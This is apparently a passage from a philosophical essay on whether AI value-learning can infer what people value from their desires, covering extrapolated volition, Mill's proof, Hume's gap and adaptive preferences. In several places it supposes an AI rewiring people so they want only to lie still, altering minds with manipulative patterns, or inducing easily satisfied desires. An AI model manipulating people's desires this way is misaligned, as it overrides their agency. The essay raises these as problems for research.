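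| Lewis | Imagines the thing in question as fully as possible | Whether she would be disposed to desire to desire it |
| Smith | Is fully rational | What she would advise her actual self to do |
| Yudkowsky | Knows more, has considered more arguments, and understands and controls herself better | What she would then want |

Most of these philosophers were trying to explain what is good for a person or what she has reason to do. Someone who uses their conditions only to find out what a person values makes a weaker claim, which leaves open whether getting those things would be good for her.

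Brandt looks at what the informed, calm version of a person wants, which can be a poor guide for the actual person. A fully informed person might long to tackle a complicated mathematical question that the actual person can't follow. A smoker's informed self has no wish to read a leaflet about lung disease, because he already knows what is in it. Railton avoids the problem by making the informed self an adviser, who would want the actual smoker to read the leaflet.

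Shemmer (2011), however, argues in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* that an informed self can't want the actual person to want something that it would be irrational for that person to want. If the smoker has only ever read that cigarettes are harmless, it would be irrational for him to want to give up something he enjoys. So his informed self must have in mind some way for him to acquire that desire rationally. Shemmer concludes that the informed self's advice is limited by the information it could reliably convey.

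Lewis's improved person needs less information than Railton's. According to Sobel, Lewis requires completely accurate powers of imagination but not knowledge of every fact. The smoker would have to imagine his future as a smoker, presumably including the illness, and Lewis would then ask whether he was disposed to want to go on wanting cigarettes. Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs. His best-known example is a man who wants to drink what is in a glass because he thinks it is gin, when it is petrol. Smith's adviser is fully rational, and how much this adds depends on whether people can be irrational in what they want for its own sake.

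### Idealised desires as a goal for a machine

Yudkowsky calls the result of improving a person's decision-making in this way her extrapolated volition. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* illustrates it with a friend who asks for orange juice. You find only lemonade in the refrigerator, guess that your friend would choose lemonade if she knew this, and bring her some. Discussion and self-knowledge can also change what people want. Someone who wants revenge on a rival family might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to societies. Someone who campaigns against green shoes, and thinks he does so out of goodness, might stop if he could see how much bitterness was behind it.

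In 2004 Yudkowsky proposed that a highly capable AI should aim at what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", as far as people's wishes then agreed. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, group this proposal with the theories of Brandt, Railton and Lewis, and recommend theories of this kind as a promising approach to machine ethics. One reason they give is that the easiest way for a powerful machine to satisfy people's desires might be to rewire people so that they wanted only to lie quietly on the ground.

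Extrapolation is supposed to prevent this, because it starts from the minds people have now. Arbital uses the example of a pill that makes whoever takes it want to kill. The pill would change what a person wanted afterwards, but it would not change the result of extrapolating from the mind she had before taking it.

A similar problem arises inside the extrapolation. Arbital's version allows a person's desires to change when she considers more arguments, but a machine might also find a pattern of rotating spirals that changed her mind by interfering with her brain. The extrapolation therefore has to include only the kinds of argument she would accept as valid. In the smoker's case, a system would need to know whether he considers a frightening film a fair way to learn about his risk or manipulation. If he has never thought about it, the system would have to extrapolate that view too.

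### Whether an idealised desire is still an empirical fact

Nobody has observed the smoker's informed desire, because he has never been informed, but it could still be a fact. A glass that has never left its shelf would break if dropped on a stone floor, and this is an ordinary empirical claim. People make similar claims about each other. For example, De Font-Reaulx mentions work by Earp and colleagues on predicting the preferences of patients too ill to express them.

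Gabriel doubts the method because a system that follows informed preferences has to apply a corrective filter to the preferences it observes, so the approach is "no longer strictly empiricist". Evidence can still supply part of this filter. Medical research has established what smoking does to people, and a researcher could tell a thousand smokers about it and record how many still wanted to smoke a month later. But records of a smoker's behaviour can't show how many facts he should learn, how long he should reflect, or how calm he has to be. The claim that he would want to stop if he were fully informed and calm can be tested only after someone specifies these details, for example by changing it to "he would want to stop after ten minutes with a doctor".

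Someone also has to decide what the facts are. Muehlhauser and Helm suggest that extrapolation might bring people's values closer together. In their example, one person wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and their desires might converge to some degree if both learned that neither exists. Both believers would reject that premise. A designer can rely on a settled scientific consensus about cigarettes, but a system that extrapolated people's religious desires would have to start from a view that many of them reject.

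Even when the conditions are settled, it may be impossible to know the answer. According to Arbital, nobody can run the full extrapolation, so people must remain uncertain about its result. A system can handle this like any other uncertainty, by assigning probabilities. If 80 per cent of smokers like this one stop wanting cigarettes when they learn the truth, the system can be fairly confident that he would too.

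A deeper problem is that there may be no single answer to be uncertain about. Suppose the smoker's desire has a strength of 4, and that he will keep smoking if it is above 4 once he knows everything. He has two things left to learn. Photographs of diseased lungs will halve his desire, while an accurate reminder of how much he enjoys smoking with his friends will add 3. The result depends on which he sees first:

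$$\text{photographs first: } \tfrac{4}{2} + 3 = 5 \qquad\qquad \text{reminder first: } \tfrac{4+3}{2} = 3.5$$

The smoker ends with the same information in both cases, but he smokes in one and stops in the other. A reasoner who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule reaches the same conclusion from the same evidence, whatever order it comes in, but nothing comparable guarantees that a person's desires will end up the same.

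An experimenter could look for order effects by giving large groups of smokers the same facts in different orders. If the groups ended up with different desires on average, order would matter for at least some people. But she could not test both orders on the same person, because he would already know the facts after the first.

A designer could fix the order, but a different order might give a different result, so she would need a reason for her choice. She could also run the extrapolation in every reasonable order and accept only the conclusions that all of them support. Similarly, a commenter in *Against utilitarianism*, an online discussion of objections to idealised desires, suggests that if equally well-informed versions of a person recommend different lives, perhaps neither life is better for him and the two are incomparable. On this view, a theory that ranked them would be too precise.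 The system might therefore have a definite answer about cigarettes but none about whether the smoker should move to the coast.

Muehlhauser and Helm are more hopeful that people have a consistent set of values. They acknowledge that people's choices change with the framing of the options, but suggest that the brain contains several systems for valuing things. One repeats whatever worked before, while another looks ahead and compares expected outcomes. If only the forward-looking system is consistent, and if people would endorse its valuations on reflection, researchers might be able to extract a person's values from it directly. That would separate a smoker's habit of lighting up after dinner from how he values the expected results of smoking. But they also report that the brain usually encodes value relative to a shifting reference point, such as what a person is paying attention to or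 thinks she owns. So even if the forward-looking system is more consistent than behaviour, its valuations may still depend on how information is presented.

### Lives that nobody can compare at once

A young woman's informed self could advise her on whether to become a nun or a trader only if it knew what each life would be like for her. Rosati (1995) asks whether people can evaluate such options except from the perspective of someone living the resulting life. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the whole approach of consulting an informed self is unworkable. In one of his examples, an adviser who has tried many of a person's possible first kisses can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

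*Against utilitarianism* reconstructs Sobel's argument as a series of options for the adviser. If she doesn't live the lives, she may miss something that only experience reveals. If she lives them one after another, the earlier ones affect the later, so after forty years of trading the convent would seem quite different to her than to a novice. If she forgets each life before starting the next, she experiences each one fresh, but her judgements at different times may conflict. Murphy (1999) reports that Sobel thinks the limitations idealisation removes help give people the capacity to value things.

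Several people have defended the idea of the adviser. Stephen Campbell suggests that she compare lives two at a time and use a points system to settle ties and circular rankings. The result would be rough, as everyday comparisons are. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, defends full-information accounts against Rosati, and the online discussion credits him with the reply that an adviser with enough memory could appreciate different viewpoints. Anton Tupa argues that the adviser could judge a life correctly from facts about it, without taking up its viewpoint, because he doubts that knowing what something is like is evaluative in any important way. But the pineapple example is a problem for this reply, since the person who has never tasted pineapple seems to lack exactly this kind of knowledge.

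Campbell's reply is enough for the smoker, because the lives he has to compare differ mainly in smoking and its effects, and his adviser doesn't need to have lived in a convent. Murphy suggests that theories with a more modest information requirement might escape the objection, and Sobel himself wrote in 2009 that informed-desire accounts were still the most plausible available. But with a modest requirement, the designer also has to decide which facts the adviser can do without. For a choice between the convent and the trading floor, the facts she leaves out could easily change the advice.

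### The same facts in different words

David Velleman raised a different objection to Brandt. People can represent the same fact in many ways, and their reaction to it may depend on how they represent it. Suppose that one in ten long-term smokers gets a certain disease. A smoker could hear that one in ten get it, hear that nine in ten escape it, see a row of ten faces with one crossed out, or spend an hour with someone dying of it. Each representation is accurate, but he might quit after meeting the dying person and not after hearing that nine in ten escape.

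Brandt wanted the exposure to the facts to be vivid, but this doesn't settle which way to present them, because an hour with a cheerful ninety-year-old smoker is vivid too. Showing the man everything, in every form, would bring back the problem of what order to show it in.

Sobel's later work contains a possible answer. He argues that idealisation is meant to give a person an accurate impression of what an option would be like as part of her life. Representations can then be judged by how accurate an impression they give. Calling the disease "respiratory discomfort" in a leaflet gives a false impression of it, even if no sentence in the leaflet is false.

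This works well for things that people experience, such as the taste of pineapple or a month in hospital, but it is less helpful for a risk. The smoker will either get the disease or not, and neither future feels like a one-in-ten chance of it. An accurate forecast would show him both futures, but he would still have to decide how much weight to give the worse one. He could weight it by its probability, as the formula does, but that is a rule for combining his reactions, and some careful people prefer to give the worst outcome more weight than that.

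### Why improve a person's desires at all

Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, questions the motive for appealing to what people would want if they were informed and calm. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check that your watch's battery is charged, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no such reason to check. Enoch argues that the same is true of desires. If a person's desires merely help her detect what is good for her, she has reason to improve them. But the theories he questions hold that her desires make things good for her, and in that case he sees no reason to prefer improved desires to the ones she has.

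Defenders can say that the desires people would have if they were informed and calm give more plausible results than their actual desires, and Enoch accepts this for the sake of argument. He objects that defenders are then adjusting the theory to fit answers they already believed, which suggests that those answers are true for some other reason.

The blog post *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives one motive for idealising. If a person's disapproval were enough to make an act wrong for her, she could never be mistaken, and reflection would be pointless. The same is true of the smoker if his current desires settle what he values. But Enoch could accept this argument and conclude instead that people can be mistaken because what they are judging does not depend on their desires.

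Sobel replies that there is something independent to get right, but it is the nature of the option, not its value. He compares idealisation to a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best. The testers clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order in case toothpaste has spoiled the first taste. They can do this without any view about which flavour she ought to prefer, and even in double-blind conditions. Someone who wants an option because she misunderstands it in a sense wants something else, and people in such cases say they didn't "really" want the thing.

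This is a good reason to inform the smoker, but a weaker reason to calm him down. Calm may help him forecast accurately if panic would make him exaggerate the danger. But if he is calm because he isn't craving a cigarette, he may underestimate how unpleasant it will be to go without one. Yudkowsky also asks what we would want if we were more the people we wished we were, which goes well beyond having an accurate view of the options. These improvements need some other defence, perhaps that the person herself wants her desires to be formed that way.

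Enoch makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary idea of value, and Sobel notes that many defenders of idealised desires do this. Enoch later replied to Sobel in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

The ice-cream test also suggests how a designer could avoid building her own opinion of smoking into a system, the way the programmer built in hers about unwanted clips. She could decide how much information people would have and what counts as calm before she sees any results, and then accept those results.

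Another worry is that the actual person may have no reason to care what her improved self wants. Rosati thinks a person's good must connect with what that person cares about, according to Norlin's (1995) review of her article. An improved self who has absorbed every fact about every possible life may care about very little that the actual person cares about. Railton also wants an account of a person's good that would not be intolerably alienating to her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, finds it undeniably attractive to link a person's good to her motivations, partly because it is otherwise hard to see why she should take an interest in that good.

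Sobel thinks that information rarely gives people desires that feel foreign to them. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and nobody refuses to ask for fear of ending up with such desires. The example is convincing because the visitors already want a good dinner, but it is less convincing as a guide to someone who hopes to become a priest and hears that her informed self would rather be a trader. Rosati objects that these accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that her ideals are part of her motivations, so an informed adviser must start from them too. This reply helps if her wish to be a priest is an ideal that would survive learning the facts, but if it wouldn't survive, she may still feel that the adviser is somebody else.

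### Hume, Kant and what reason can judge

The smoker might learn everything about cigarettes, stay calm, and still want to smoke. He could then be mistaken only if reason can judge people's ends, meaning the things they want for their own sake, and not just their means.

David Hume thought reason could not judge ends. In a passage that de Font-Reaulx quotes, Hume imagines asking a man why he exercises. The man wants to keep his health, and he wants his health because sickness is painful, but if asked why he hates pain, he can't give any reason. *What might superintelligences value?*, a short Oxford University Press article on the same dispute, describes Hume's followers as holding that learning about the world can tell people how to satisfy their desires but shouldn't change them. A reader's comment under the article corrects this with the example of a man who wants to drink from a glass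 he believes contains gin. He will stop wanting to drink it if he learns that it contains petrol, and Hume could agree, because the man's underlying desire for gin is unchanged.

On Hume's view, information can raise the smoker's estimate of his chance of illness from 1 to 20 percent, but no fact requires him to count illness as −100. If illness is worth only −10 to him, then smoking is worth $5 - 10 \times 0.20 = 3$, and he has made no error in reasoning. Gabriel, writing about AI, concludes that full information and good reasoning about means are compatible with any end, including harming oneself or other people.

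Followers of Immanuel Kant hold that ends can also be rational or irrational. According to the Oxford University Press article, they think that some things are worth wanting and others are not, that knowledge should change people's desires accordingly, and that the desires of rational beings will eventually converge. Gabriel gives the example of a person who devotes his life to counting blades of grass, to the detriment of his health and everyone he knows. On Hume's view he is rational as long as he counts efficiently, but on the view that Gabriel attributes to Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen, he is irrational because his goal is worthless.

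The dispute also affects what it means for a machine to learn values. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) discusses an argument, rooted in Aristotle and Hume, that no system can learn a final end. The chess program AlphaZero learned to value its queen because the queen usually helps it win, but it did not learn to value winning. To learn that, it would have needed a further standard by which winning counted as success, and that standard would then have been its real final end.

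Petersen thinks that a system can still learn what a vague end consists of. Ebenezer Scrooge, in *A Christmas Carol*, may have wanted to be happy from the beginning and wrongly believed that happiness meant hoarding money. If so, he made a vague end more specific when he changed.

A real decision shows how much can remain open when the facts are in. The decision theorist Howard Raiffa had to choose between staying at Columbia University and moving to Harvard. According to an often-repeated story, a colleague told him to apply his own theories, and he answered that this was serious. In fact he and his wife did score the two options on ten objectives. Petersen illustrates the problem with three objectives and invented scores:

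| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

Harvard wins by 67 to 61 if the weights are 5, 3 and 2, but Columbia wins by 69 to 61 if they are 3, 3 and 4. More information about the universities would make the scores more accurate but would not determine the weights. A follower of Hume would say that the Raiffas' desires determine the right weights, and that if they don't, neither answer is correct. Petersen finds it hard to believe that such choices are arbitrary, since people worry over them as though one answer were better. He proposes that a person or machine should look for the weights that best fit everything else it believes and wants.

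The search for a good fit carries a risk that Petersen calls thinkful wishing, the reverse of wishful thinking. A smoker who struggles to quit, for example, might conclude that he doesn't much care about reaching eighty. His beliefs and desires would then fit together better than before, but he probably wouldn't have learned anything about what he values.

A designer who sided with Hume would have the system estimate how much a person values each outcome for its own sake, and then correct that person's beliefs about how to get it. Since two fully informed people might always want different things, data about other people would be only a rough guide to what any one person values. If the smoker knew the risks and still wanted cigarettes, the system would record that he valued smoking, just as it would record that the man who counts grass valued counting it.

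A Kantian designer would also require people's ends to pass a test. If she expected rational people to converge, she would treat a lasting disagreement between informed people as a sign that at least one of them had made a mistake, and would use data about everyone to work out what each person would want. Her system might report that the man with the grass would want something else if he were fully rational, even if his own record contained no evidence of this.

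She would have to write the test first, and Gabriel notes that even people who believe in such a test agree on little about which ends would pass it. The commenter on the Oxford University Press article makes her task look harder still by arguing that Kant's basic principle is purely formal and doesn't direct anyone towards a particular end. A system built on it could check whether someone's principle of action could hold for everybody, which might rule out lying to get a loan. But it probably couldn't settle whether a man who knows the risks should care more about his health than about his cigarettes.

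## From what people desire to what is valuable

A system with a complete and accurate list of the late-night viewer's desires, with the ones she stands by marked, might be able to infer what she values. It would still have to find out whether those things are worth valuing and what it ought to do for her. John Stuart Mill made the best-known attempt to derive what is worth desiring from facts about what people desire.

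### Mill's comparison with sight

Mill, in *Utilitarianism*, published in 1863, wanted to show that happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake. He accepted that nobody can prove such a claim in the ordinary sense, but thought people could still produce evidence for it. The only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, and the only proof that a sound is audible is that people hear it. In the same way, he argued, the "sole evidence" that something is desirable is that people actually desire it. The rest of the argument runs roughly like this:

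1. Each person desires her own happiness, so her happiness is a good to her, and the general happiness is a good to everyone taken together.
2. People desire nothing else for its own sake, except as a part of happiness.
3. So happiness is the only thing desirable for its own sake.

The second step looks false, because people also want virtue and money. Mill replied that something a person first wants as a means can become part of her happiness. For example, some people come to want to own money more than to spend it, though it is worth no more in itself than a heap of pebbles. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill’s Proof of the Principle of Utility* (2019) considers a less literal reading, in which Mill denies that anyone wants virtue for itself and explains why some people seem to.

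Mill treated the second step as a question of fact that people could settle by observing themselves and others. He was confident that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are two names for one psychological fact. The experiments in which rats' wanting and liking diverged count against this claim. Sayre-McCord (2001), in *Mill's “Proof” of the Principle of Utility*, defends much of the argument but finds it hard to see why Mill expected the evidence to support the claim.

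Someone can reject Mill's claim about happiness but keep his comparison with sight. She would then hold that people desire many things for their own sake, and that each desire is some evidence that its object is worth wanting. This is the part of Mill's argument that a value-learning system could use. But Mill also thought that people often keep doing things out of habit that they no longer desire, and that the results of habit give no reason to presume that anything is good in itself. If the viewer swipes out of habit, then by Mill's standard her swipes are not even weak evidence that the videos are desirable.

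### Moore's objection and a reply to it

The philosopher G. E. Moore thought the comparison with sight was a blunder. In *Hedonism*, a chapter of his *Principia Ethica* (1903), he pointed out that "visible" means able to be seen, whereas "desirable" means deserving to be desired, much as "detestable" means deserving to be detested. So although seeing an object proves that it is visible, desiring it does not prove that it is desirable. Moore added that bad desires seem possible, and that Mill himself calls some objects of desire better and nobler than others, a distinction Mill could not draw if whatever people desired were automatically good.

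In *J. S. Mill's “Proof” Of The Principle Of Utility*, Atkinson describes a second apparent fallacy, the move from each person's happiness to everyone's. If twenty people apply for one job, getting it would be good for each of them, but it doesn't follow that any outcome is good for all twenty. A system that adds up many people's desires needs a separate argument for adding them.

Sayre-McCord thinks Moore misread Mill. On his reading, Mill took desire as evidence that something is desirable and never equated being desired with being desirable. When a woman sees a tomato as red, she has evidence that it is red, although "red" doesn't mean "seen as red" and her eyes can mislead her. Similarly, to desire something is to see it as good, so bad desires are possible for the same reason that optical illusions are. A desire is still evidence even when other evidence outweighs it.

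Millgram (2000), in *Mill's proof of the principle of utility*, finds the argument tight but deeply incoherent. According to Sayre-McCord, Millgram thinks Mill was counting on people eventually coming to desire the general happiness. The proof would then depend on people accepting its conclusion but give them no reason to accept it.

The evidence reading is the more useful one for value learning, but it raises a difficulty for machines. Sayre-McCord locates the evidence in the content of the experience, not in the fact that someone has it. When a person longs for rest, rest appears good to her, and that appearance is her evidence. A system that records her longing has only the fact that she wants rest, without the appearance that rest is good.

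To infer what is valuable from what people desire, the system would have to assume that people's desires are a fairly reliable guide to what is worth wanting. Similarly, a colour-blind man can learn from other people that a light is red, but he needs some reason to trust their eyesight. An optician can test eyesight with a printed chart, but people have no agreed standard of value against which to test desires.

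### Hume's gap

David Hume complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morals move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining how. Philosophers usually conclude from this that purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what is good or what anyone ought to do.

Suppose a survey finds that 90 per cent of a platform's users want it to hide posts by supporters of a rival football club. It doesn't follow that the platform ought to hide them. That would follow if we added the premise that a platform ought to show people what they want, but the survey doesn't support that premise. Hume's point is about what follows logically, so desires can still be evidence of value. But anyone who treats them as evidence relies on an assumption about value that didn't come from the desires.

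Gabriel applies the point to machine learning. Some researchers have hoped to avoid writing down moral principles by letting a system learn from examples. It could imitate a moral expert, or infer values from the behaviour of many people. Designers could also let artificial agents evolve in a simulated society and keep the most moral ones. Gabriel replies that each method needs an answer to an ethical question before the learning begins. Someone must choose the expert, decide whether the data should include the behaviour of sociopaths, or say what makes one agent more moral than another. People's existing choices and beliefs can't settle these questions, because people could be mistaken. He concludes that learning from people's choices won't by itself make a system ethical, though he sees good reasons for training systems to understand human values.

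A system could predict people's desires perfectly and still be wrong about what is valuable. Suppose one learned to predict exactly what the people of Huckleberry Finn's home town would choose, approve of and say on reflection. It would conclude that anyone who finds Jim, who has escaped from slavery, should return him to his owner, and more data from the town would only strengthen that conclusion.

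### The radio man, the vengeful man and the contented sister

Warren Quinn's example of a man who switches on every radio he comes across is a problem for inferring value from desire, because nobody can find anything good about the radios being on. Quinn concluded that a bare disposition to do something gives a person no reason to do it. A follower of Mill can agree by denying that the man has a desire at all. Sayre-McCord counts Quinn, Dennis Stampe and T. M. Scanlon among recent defenders of views like Mill's, on which wanting something involves seeing some good in it. The man sees no good in the radios being on, so on these views he has no desire that could count as evidence of value. But this reply requires giving up the action-based theory of desire, on which being disposed to do something is enough for wanting to do it.

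The reply doesn't work for a desire to harm someone. Imagine a man who wants his former business partner ruined. The idea delights him, the ruin seems good to him, and on calm reflection he approves of wanting it. If desires are evidence of value, his desire is some evidence that the ruin would be good.

A defender can say that the partner's desire to avoid ruin outweighs the vengeful man's desire to ruin him. Suppose both can be measured on one scale, where the vengeful man's desire has a strength of 3 and the partner's has a strength of 100. If forty people come to want the partner's ruin as much as the vengeful man does, their desires add up to 120 and outweigh his. Yet most people would not think his ruin any better because forty people wanted it. Either these desires should count for nothing, or the partner has a right that no total can override. In both cases, the judgement is based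 on something other than the strength of the desires.

Dale and Saad (2024) argue in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* that aligning AI with human preferences could cause a catastrophe as easily as prevent one, given humanity's moral record and the sadists and sociopaths among us.

Deprivation creates the opposite problem, because it can leave people wanting too little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, citing the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, point out that preferences adapt to what is available. For example, a woman might marry into a household that never lets her study or earn money. She wants enough food and no quarrels, and she has both. Her younger sister, a lawyer, wants ten things and has seven. If we measure their well-being by the share of their desires they satisfy, the elder sister scores 100 per cent and the younger 70. A system designed to raise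 these scores could do so by teaching the younger sister to want less.

The elder sister's desires may be calm, stable and fully endorsed, so the tests that set aside the viewer's impulses would not exclude any of them. The food and peace she wants are worth having, but it would be a mistake to infer that an education would be worth nothing to her because she doesn't want one. If desire is the only evidence of what is desirable, her own desires provide no evidence in favour of school. A follower of Mill would have to get that evidence from other people, such as women who have lived both with and without an education.

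### Counting only some desires

On a desire-satisfaction theory of well-being, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she desires. Heathwood counts only desires for things that attract the person. This restriction explains why the radio man, who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, gains nothing by doing so, since turning them on doesn't appeal to him.

The restriction helps less with the vengeful man, who finds his partner's ruin very appealing, so the theory implies that the ruin would benefit him. That may be acceptable, because the theory is only about benefit, and something can benefit one person and still be bad overall.

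If all the sisters' desires are equally strong, a theory that adds up satisfied desires, instead of taking the proportion satisfied, would give the lawyer 7 and her sister 2, which is more believable. But adding them up also gives a system a reason to create new desires that are easy to satisfy. Heathwood can exclude the craving for Parfit's drug if the injections don't really attract the person who takes them. He can't so easily exclude a harmless fondness for coloured lights that a system has induced in someone and then satisfies all day.

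A desire-satisfaction theory covers part of what is valuable, which is what is good for the person who has the desires. What is good for a person can differ from what they value, as it does for the smoker who spends a miserable month resisting his cravings. The theory doesn't cover what is good overall, so it can't determine whether a system should help the vengeful man. Philosophers also support the theory with judgements about cases like these, and a larger record of people's desires would not replace those judgements.

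### Value as a fact about informed desire

Naturalists about value think that facts about value are ordinary facts that observation and science can investigate. A naturalist can adopt the full-information theories and hold that to be valuable is simply to be what people would want if they were informed and calm. On this view, a system that discovered what people would want under those conditions would have discovered what is valuable.

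Moore rejected every theory of this kind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he held that goodness is simple, cannot be analysed in non-moral terms, and is distinct from all the properties science studies. He called the denial of this the naturalistic fallacy. His best-known argument is that any analysis of goodness in non-moral terms leaves open whether a thing is good. For example, someone can know that informed people would want a thing and still sensibly ask whether it is good. If "good" just meant "wanted by informed people", the question would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried.

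Naturalists have an effective answer to Moore, who, as the encyclopedia notes, did not distinguish the concept of goodness from the property. Before anyone had worked out the chemistry, people could sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, and it was. "Water" and "H₂O" express different concepts but refer to the same substance. An open question therefore shows at most that two expressions differ in meaning.

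This reply would reach what is valuable if the naturalist's identity were true, but it is hard to find out whether it is. Chemists could collect water from rivers and test it, whereas philosophers test a theory of value by comparing its results with their judgements about cases, such as that of the vengeful man. Suppose he learns everything about his partner's suffering, stays perfectly calm, and wants it even more. The naturalist can say that the ruin is valuable relative to him, but this gives up on a single answer for everyone. She can make the bold prediction that all informed people would want the same things. Or she can add the condition that the person be fair-minded, which gives a better answer, but only because she has decided that fairness matters.

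Information may help more with the elder sister, who might want an education if she knew what having one was like. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that this approach covers every case. When an oppressive or addictive environment changes what someone wants, the new preferences are no more informed than the old ones, so a system has no obvious reason to favor them. For the pill that makes people want to kill, Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating from an earlier state of mind, but a system can't always do that. If the elder sister grew up expecting very little, she may have no such earlier state to go back to.

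### Reward as evidence about oneself

In *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, Wentworth and Lorell start from the way people talk about changing their minds. Someone says she thought she wanted a thing until she tried it, or that a goal she pursued for years was more a social script than her own. They take these remarks as strong evidence that people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs as they learn more. They suggest that the evidence people use to form these beliefs is reward, meaning the brain's positive and negative responses to what happens or comes to mind.

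Their example is a person eating escamoles for the first time. He enjoys the taste and concludes that escamoles are good. Then he learns that they are ant larvae, pictures them squirming, feels disgusted, and lowers his estimate of how good they are. When he learns that they are healthy, he raises his estimate without any new reward, because he already believes that he values health. Later he reflects that people have an automatic aversion to putting insects in their mouths. This aversion explains his disgust, which makes the disgust weaker evidence about his values, so he partly reverses the earlier reduction.

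Statisticians call this last step explaining away, and a simple model shows how it works. Let us say he feels disgust if eating larvae conflicts with his values, if he has the automatic aversion, or both, and otherwise never. At first he gives the conflict a probability of 0.2 and the aversion a probability of 0.5, and treats them as independent. The probability of disgust is then $1 - 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.6$. When he feels disgusted, the probability of a conflict rises to

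$$P(\text{conflict} \mid \text{disgust}) = \frac{0.2}{0.6} \approx 0.33$$

If he then learns that he has the aversion, he knows he was certain to feel disgust with or without a conflict. His disgust is therefore no longer evidence about his values, and the probability of a conflict returns to 0.2.

A system could reason about the viewer in the same way. If almost everyone feels a jolt of interest when a new clip starts, her jolt is poor evidence that she values the clips. The proposal is a reasonable account of how feelings can inform people even though they are sometimes wrong. But, as with the pineapple, a person who comes to like ant larvae may have acquired a value rather than discovered one.

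This reply addresses only what a person values. Wentworth and Lorell describe values as something inside a person's mind, for which choices and statements are imperfect proxies. They hope to bridge the gap between facts about the world and what a particular person values. The vengeful man could use their method flawlessly and learn that revenge matters to him more than he had realised, but this would leave open whether revenge is worth having.

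### Reasons and roles

Another criticism is that desires and preferences are the wrong things for a system to collect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call preference a thin concept because it conveys only that one option is ranked above another. Concepts such as health, beauty and humour are thick because they describe a thing as well as evaluate it. Two friends may both prefer the same film, one because it is funny and the other because her brother worked on it. Their rankings are identical, but a system would need their reasons to recommend a second film to each of them. Such reasons can include desires, judgements, such as that a film is artistic enough to be worth seeing, and acts of will, such as committing oneself to a career.

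A person's preference rankings also don't show whether she ought to have those preferences. Expected utility theory requires preferences to be consistent and specifies how to satisfy them, but the vengeful man can satisfy all its axioms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that the theory gives no guidance on how to value animal lives or when a democracy may trade equality for efficiency.

Another problem is that a person's values don't always fit on one scale, as when she chooses between political freedom and material security. A system that must score each life she could lead will treat one as better, and might then steer her towards it before she has decided.

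Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead meet the standards of the roles they fill. They think current training already works this way to some extent, since the people who rate a chatbot's answers mostly judge how helpful or harmless they are, rather than what the raters themselves would like. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted stories. Even if that settles what users would enjoy, the designers might still give copyright holders a veto.

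The relevant standard for a general-purpose system is that of a good assistant, which admits uncertainty about what a person wants, leaves hard choices to her, and puts her values ahead of her passing requests. Such an assistant may try to talk an angry person out of hurting someone, and may refuse to help. It could therefore understand the vengeful man's desire perfectly without trying to satisfy it.

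Researchers still commonly treat values as preferences. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) annotated 94 papers on value alignment for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* and found that most never define values and rely heavily on preferences as a substitute. They also worry that if developers replace human raters with synthetic data and language-model judges, people could lose other ways to contest the values a system adopts.

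Someone who thinks values can be inferred from desires can accept much of this. They can argue that wanting to be honest, or wanting a promise kept, is also a desire, and that the reasons behind it are further desires and beliefs a system could learn. They can also point out that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still use preferences as data from which a system learns the standards for its role. But they have to give up the idea that a ranking of options is enough to infer what people value.

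She can also ask where the standards come from. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate and agree on them, so the standards depend on what people are willing to accept. In Huck's town, the accepted standards for a good neighbour required returning Jim. The proposal improves on this by giving Jim a say. But that he should have one is a moral principle, and a system could not have learned it by recording what most of his neighbours wanted.

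### Where desires come from

Sight and desire, which Mill compares, may also differ in how evolution shaped them. People have some reason to trust their eyes, because animals that misjudged where a cliff ended left fewer descendants. The philosopher Sharon Street argues that people have no comparable reason to trust their values, because natural selection shaped those values to a large extent and there is no reason to believe that knowing the truth about value would have helped anyone reproduce.

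Dale and Saad introduce evolutionary debunking arguments with an example adapted from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill. The premises are that selection shaped certain values and that it doesn't track what is really valuable, and the conclusion is that those values are unjustified.

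Some of these arguments are local, meaning they target particular values. Philosophers have used them against retribution, egoism and favouring one's own species. If a taste for revenge spread because it discouraged cheats, it would have spread whether or not revenge was good, so the vengeful man's sense that his partner's ruin is good would be poor evidence that it is. Other arguments are global and target all moral values at once. If a global argument succeeded, people could not even make a reasonable guess about which values to give a machine.

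On the question of what a person values, the defender's simplest answer is that the vengeful man wants revenge however he came to want it. An argument about the origins of that desire gives a system no reason to remove it from the list of his desires. The argument might still matter indirectly because, as Dale and Saad note, people may themselves want their values to take account of such evidence. If the vengeful man would drop his grudge on learning where it came from, that is a fact about his informed desires.

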